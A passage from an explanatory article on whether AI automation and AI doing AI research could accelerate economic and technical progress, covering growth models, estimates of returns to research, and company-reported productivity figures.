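| Almost everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Even unlimited cognitive work raises output by only about 19% when σ is 0.3. The formula holds everyone else's work fixed, so output would rise further if people whose cognitive tasks disappeared took up nursing or building. Kording and Marinescu expect this shift to physical work in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They also conclude that the value of extra intelligence levels off if it needs physical inputs, but can keep growing if it replaces them. Better teaching materials, for example, still need a teacher and a classroom.

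Nobody has measured σ between thinking and physical work directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value from studies of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, and Jones and Tonetti rely on similar studies. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. The decline supports a σ below 1 for the economy as a whole, but research may be different.

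The limits in the table also assume that the set of automated tasks stays the same, but historically it has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when. Their main calculation implies that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Halving the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported reduces that figure to 0.1 points.

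In one model of future growth, new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines everywhere keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If they all improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, provided that machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

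*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% it attributes to Jones's fastest scenario. Its author thinks machines will take over the remaining human tasks much sooner than Jones allows.

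## Are the returns high enough for AI research to accelerate itself?

When AI systems do AI research, their work adds to research capacity. Progress keeps speeding up only if that capacity grows faster than improvements get harder to find. Most estimates hold the number of human researchers and computing hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

### Bostrom's model of self-improvement

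In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word "recalcitrance" for the amount of work it takes to make a system one unit more intelligent. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, wrote Bostrom's model as an equation. Once a system does nearly all the work of improving itself, its intelligence I grows according to

dI/dt = c I^α

where c is a constant and α depends on recalcitrance. A more intelligent system does more work, but each further unit of intelligence may also take more work. If these two effects cancel out, α is 0. If recalcitrance stays the same, α is 1. The table starts with an intelligence of 1 and sets c at 0.1 per year.

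| α | Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises in proportion | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Rises more slowly | Polynomial | 1.56 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | Stays the same | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Falls | Explosive | 2 | 10 | Infinite from year 10 |

When the equation gives an infinite value, it no longer describes anything real, because some physical limit would stop the growth first. When α is 0.5, the system gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, which happens only when α is above 1.

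Bostrom suggested that Moore's law might be a case of falling recalcitrance, where further improvement gets easier. Hoffman finds this unconvincing because chipmakers have kept increasing the resources they put into research, a trend Bloom and colleagues also found.

The value of α depends on the scale of measurement, as it did for chess programs. Exponential growth in playing strength has an α of 1, but the same growth measured in Elo points has an α of 0. Economists therefore often measure an AI system's efficiency, the useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. Efficiency has a natural unit because doubling it lets a company run twice as many AI workers on the same chips.

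### One round of research or many

For AI research to keep accelerating, its discoveries must improve AI tools quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further discoveries. A high return on one round of research is not enough. Suppose new AI tools let a company's researchers make discoveries five times as fast. If the tools then stay the same while discoveries get harder, progress slows down again.

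Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, illustrate the difference with a company whose chips can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next table compares two assumptions about how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Time | Papers needed, if the number rises by half each time | Time |
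|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Under both assumptions, each paper contributes less than the one before. Progress still speeds up under the second assumption, with efficiency doubling faster and faster until it would be infinite after eight months, but it slows under the first. The pace stays constant between these cases, when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the company then has twice as many AI researchers to write them.

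Jones's equation gives the same dividing line. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort R is proportional to efficiency A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to

A^(λ−β)

where λ is the duplication parameter and β is idea difficulty. The growth rate rises with efficiency only if λ is greater than β. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, so the condition for acceleration is that r is above 1. In Bostrom's model, this corresponds to an α of 1 + λ − β.

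The returns r also equal the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For the next table, we assume that λ is 1, r stays constant and the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Efficiency when cumulative effort doubles | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.8 times | 15% longer | 160 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 4,096 times |
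| 1.07 | 2.1 times | 4% shorter | 110,000 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 37% shorter | Infinite after 2.7 months |

Even at an r of 0.83, the system becomes 160 times as efficient in a year, so progress can be very fast without accelerating. Forethought makes the same point with an r of 0.7, where efficiency would rise about 30-fold in just under a year. It thinks this may be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefit from more and better chips.

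Acceleration would be hard to notice at first if r were only slightly above 1. At an r of 1.07, efficiency would have to double about 15 times before the doubling time halved, and the system would then be about 40,000 times as efficient. Software might reach a physical limit before then.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed AI systems doing all of AI research, so economists estimate r from human research. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Forethought, for example, cites a typical improvement of 28% a year across many families of algorithms, while the number of people in relevant work grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, although Forethought considers this estimate especially uncertain.

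Most of the other estimates are lower. The first four rows of this table come from a list by Tadepalli, and the last three are estimates by Epoch AI that Forethought cites.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another analysis | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
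| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 | – |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | – |

Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, but the ranges for chess and vision include values above and below 1. Most of the estimates also don't measure the cost of running an AI researcher. Those for vision and language measure the computing power needed to train a system, not to run it.

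Forethought argues that such figures leave out two kinds of progress. Developers also improve finished models, for example by giving them better instructions and tools, and new models can do things that older ones could not do however much was spent on running them. Forethought thinks each might double r, and its best guess for r is 1 to 4.

It then lowers this guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing number of chips to experiment with, and AI researchers in this scenario would not. Some past progress may also have come from finding the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of these improvements.

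More efficient software would make up for part of the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power, although in Douglas's experience, small-scale results often fail to carry over to larger models. Training time wouldn't necessarily stop the process either. If an improvement made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

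These are reasons to expect r to lie within a broad range, but they do not establish whether it is above or below 1. Forethought's adjustments are judgements, and any one of them is large enough to change the answer. Forethought also expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero when software is as good as the hardware allows.

### More AI workers and more tasks they can do

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement, because a single value of r does not show whether AI systems can do every part of research. Greater efficiency lets a fixed number of chips do more work on the tasks AI can already perform, which is like adding AI workers. Greater capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

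In his model, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks that only people can do may become a bottleneck. The table shows total research output, relative to what the human researchers would produce alone, when σ is 0.61, his main value.

| AI labour for each human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 9 people | 4.2 times the output | 10 | 10 |
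| Equal to 90 people | 5.4 | 64 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but supplies only as much labour as nine people per human researcher, output rises at most tenfold. Making AI more capable would then spread the same labour over more tasks.

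Research on AI raises both efficiency and capability. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The returns are then

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Progress accelerates without limit only if the efficiency returns and the capability returns are both above 1. In the long run, the lower of the two determines the pace. The efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI workers. The capability returns measure how fast research raises the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Capability does not need to improve as fast when σ is higher, because other tasks can more easily make up for the ones AI cannot do.

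### How large are the two returns?

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have risen about 2.4-fold. But the 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. The table shows the returns each estimate would imply by itself.

| What became more efficient | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
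|---|---|---|---|
| Running open language models at a fixed score on science questions | One half | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models | One sixth | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems | One sixth | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | One sixth | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They attributed a 2,700-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, and only about a 2.6-fold gain to other changes. This matters because Tadepalli's model keeps the number of chips fixed. If most improvements need ever larger training runs, software progress could nearly stop once computing power stopped growing.

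*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical data cannot show how well that search would work.

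The efficiency returns also depend on how we measure research effort. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure instead of staff growth at leading companies raises the returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Including the computing power used for experiments lowers them to 0.8.

His estimate of the capability returns is higher, at 3.45. No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so he uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

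The 60% figure depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, for which there is little data. Tadepalli calculated it from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour halves it to about 30%, which lowers the capability returns to 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks cannot replace one another at all, also lowers them to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers them to 0.5.

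The estimate would also be too high if the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, as Naam argues. A constant gap would not matter, because Tadepalli uses only the growth rate of the horizon. With his other main values unchanged, the capability returns would stay above 1 unless horizons for real research took about 15 months or longer to double.

To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible values.

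| | Main estimate | Range covering 95% of simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that AI research will accelerate itself. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, which may differ from what comes next.

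He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

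The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an acceleration even if both returns are above 1. The model also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as more efficient at that task, not more capable, so it may miss an acceleration that depends on exceptional judgement.

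### How much must each better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues follow one cycle of improvement. More efficient software produces more capable AI models, which make research more productive, which leads to more efficient software. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method.

They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that r is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort must then double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. For 4.5 points to double research effort, each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

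The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%.

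Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point.

But the gain per point appears to be rising. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the full fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Acceleration could therefore have begun even if the average over the whole period is below the threshold.

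The threshold is uncertain too. The table recalculates it for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and inputs only tripled, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for AI research to accelerate itself. Inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that acceleration has not begun therefore depends on a few rough growth rates.

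These calculations also leave out money. Better AI can earn more, which pays for more chips and data. Hoffman models an AI project that divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. If intelligence is proportional to software^0.6 × hardware^0.6 and hardware is fixed, improving the software gives only polynomial growth. If the project can also buy hardware at a constant price, the exponents add up to 1.2 and growth becomes explosive. In practice, a project that bought many more chips would probably push up their price, and factories and power stations take time to build.

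### What AI companies report

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI helps their research, but few correspond to a term in these models. For example, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is twice the productivity gain its staff reported, and extra code does not necessarily make a better AI model.

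Faster coding also leaves other work to be done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress this way would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the observed gain is really fourfold, but argues that a real fourfold gain would matter much more than Anthropic suggests. It guesses that progress would double in pace if researchers worked about five times as fast. At a constant elasticity, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and about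 80% on Redwood's.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure closer to the share of tasks in Tadepalli's model. The company divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the results because Anthropic published only totals, without the list of tasks or their ratings.

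Even an accurate total would be easy to misread. In his model, automating the first half of the tasks raises the ceiling on research output about sixfold, and so does going from 80% to 90%, though that change looks much smaller on a chart, because both halve the share left to people. Outsiders would also need to know whether AI systems can do the remaining tasks at all, since a few hard tasks could limit overall progress even while progress on easy ones continues.

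Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is more direct evidence on whether AI can take over the parts of research that require judgement. But it covers individual decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at whole projects partly because they gave up good ideas too early.

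METR has measured returns to AI research labour more directly by giving agents different budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more AI researchers soon stops helping. However, this is a single, heavily studied problem, and the results don't cover later agents.

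### Would an acceleration be visible?

Rapid progress alone does not show that AI research is accelerating itself, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for a good result. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress.

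In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) separates the speed of progress from its tendency to amplify itself. He measures that tendency with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI systems to the next. More chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing this number.

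The time it takes to develop a new system limits how fast the effect can grow. For example, if the reproduction number is 1.2 and a new system takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% every six months, however much a company spends. During the first few generations, this growth would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

Measuring each company separately could also miss an acceleration. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither would accelerate alone. If each learns enough from the other to add 0.4, the number for the two together is 1.1. A ban on sharing results might then stop the acceleration.

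Acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, so the parts that improve least would hold back the rest. AI may also get better at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without getting much better at most of the work people pay for.

Published evidence is too limited to answer these questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three figures in particular: how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances comes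 from AI.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software progress, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His estimate could be compatible with the lower ones, because a system that can build its successor will accelerate progress only if the returns are high enough.
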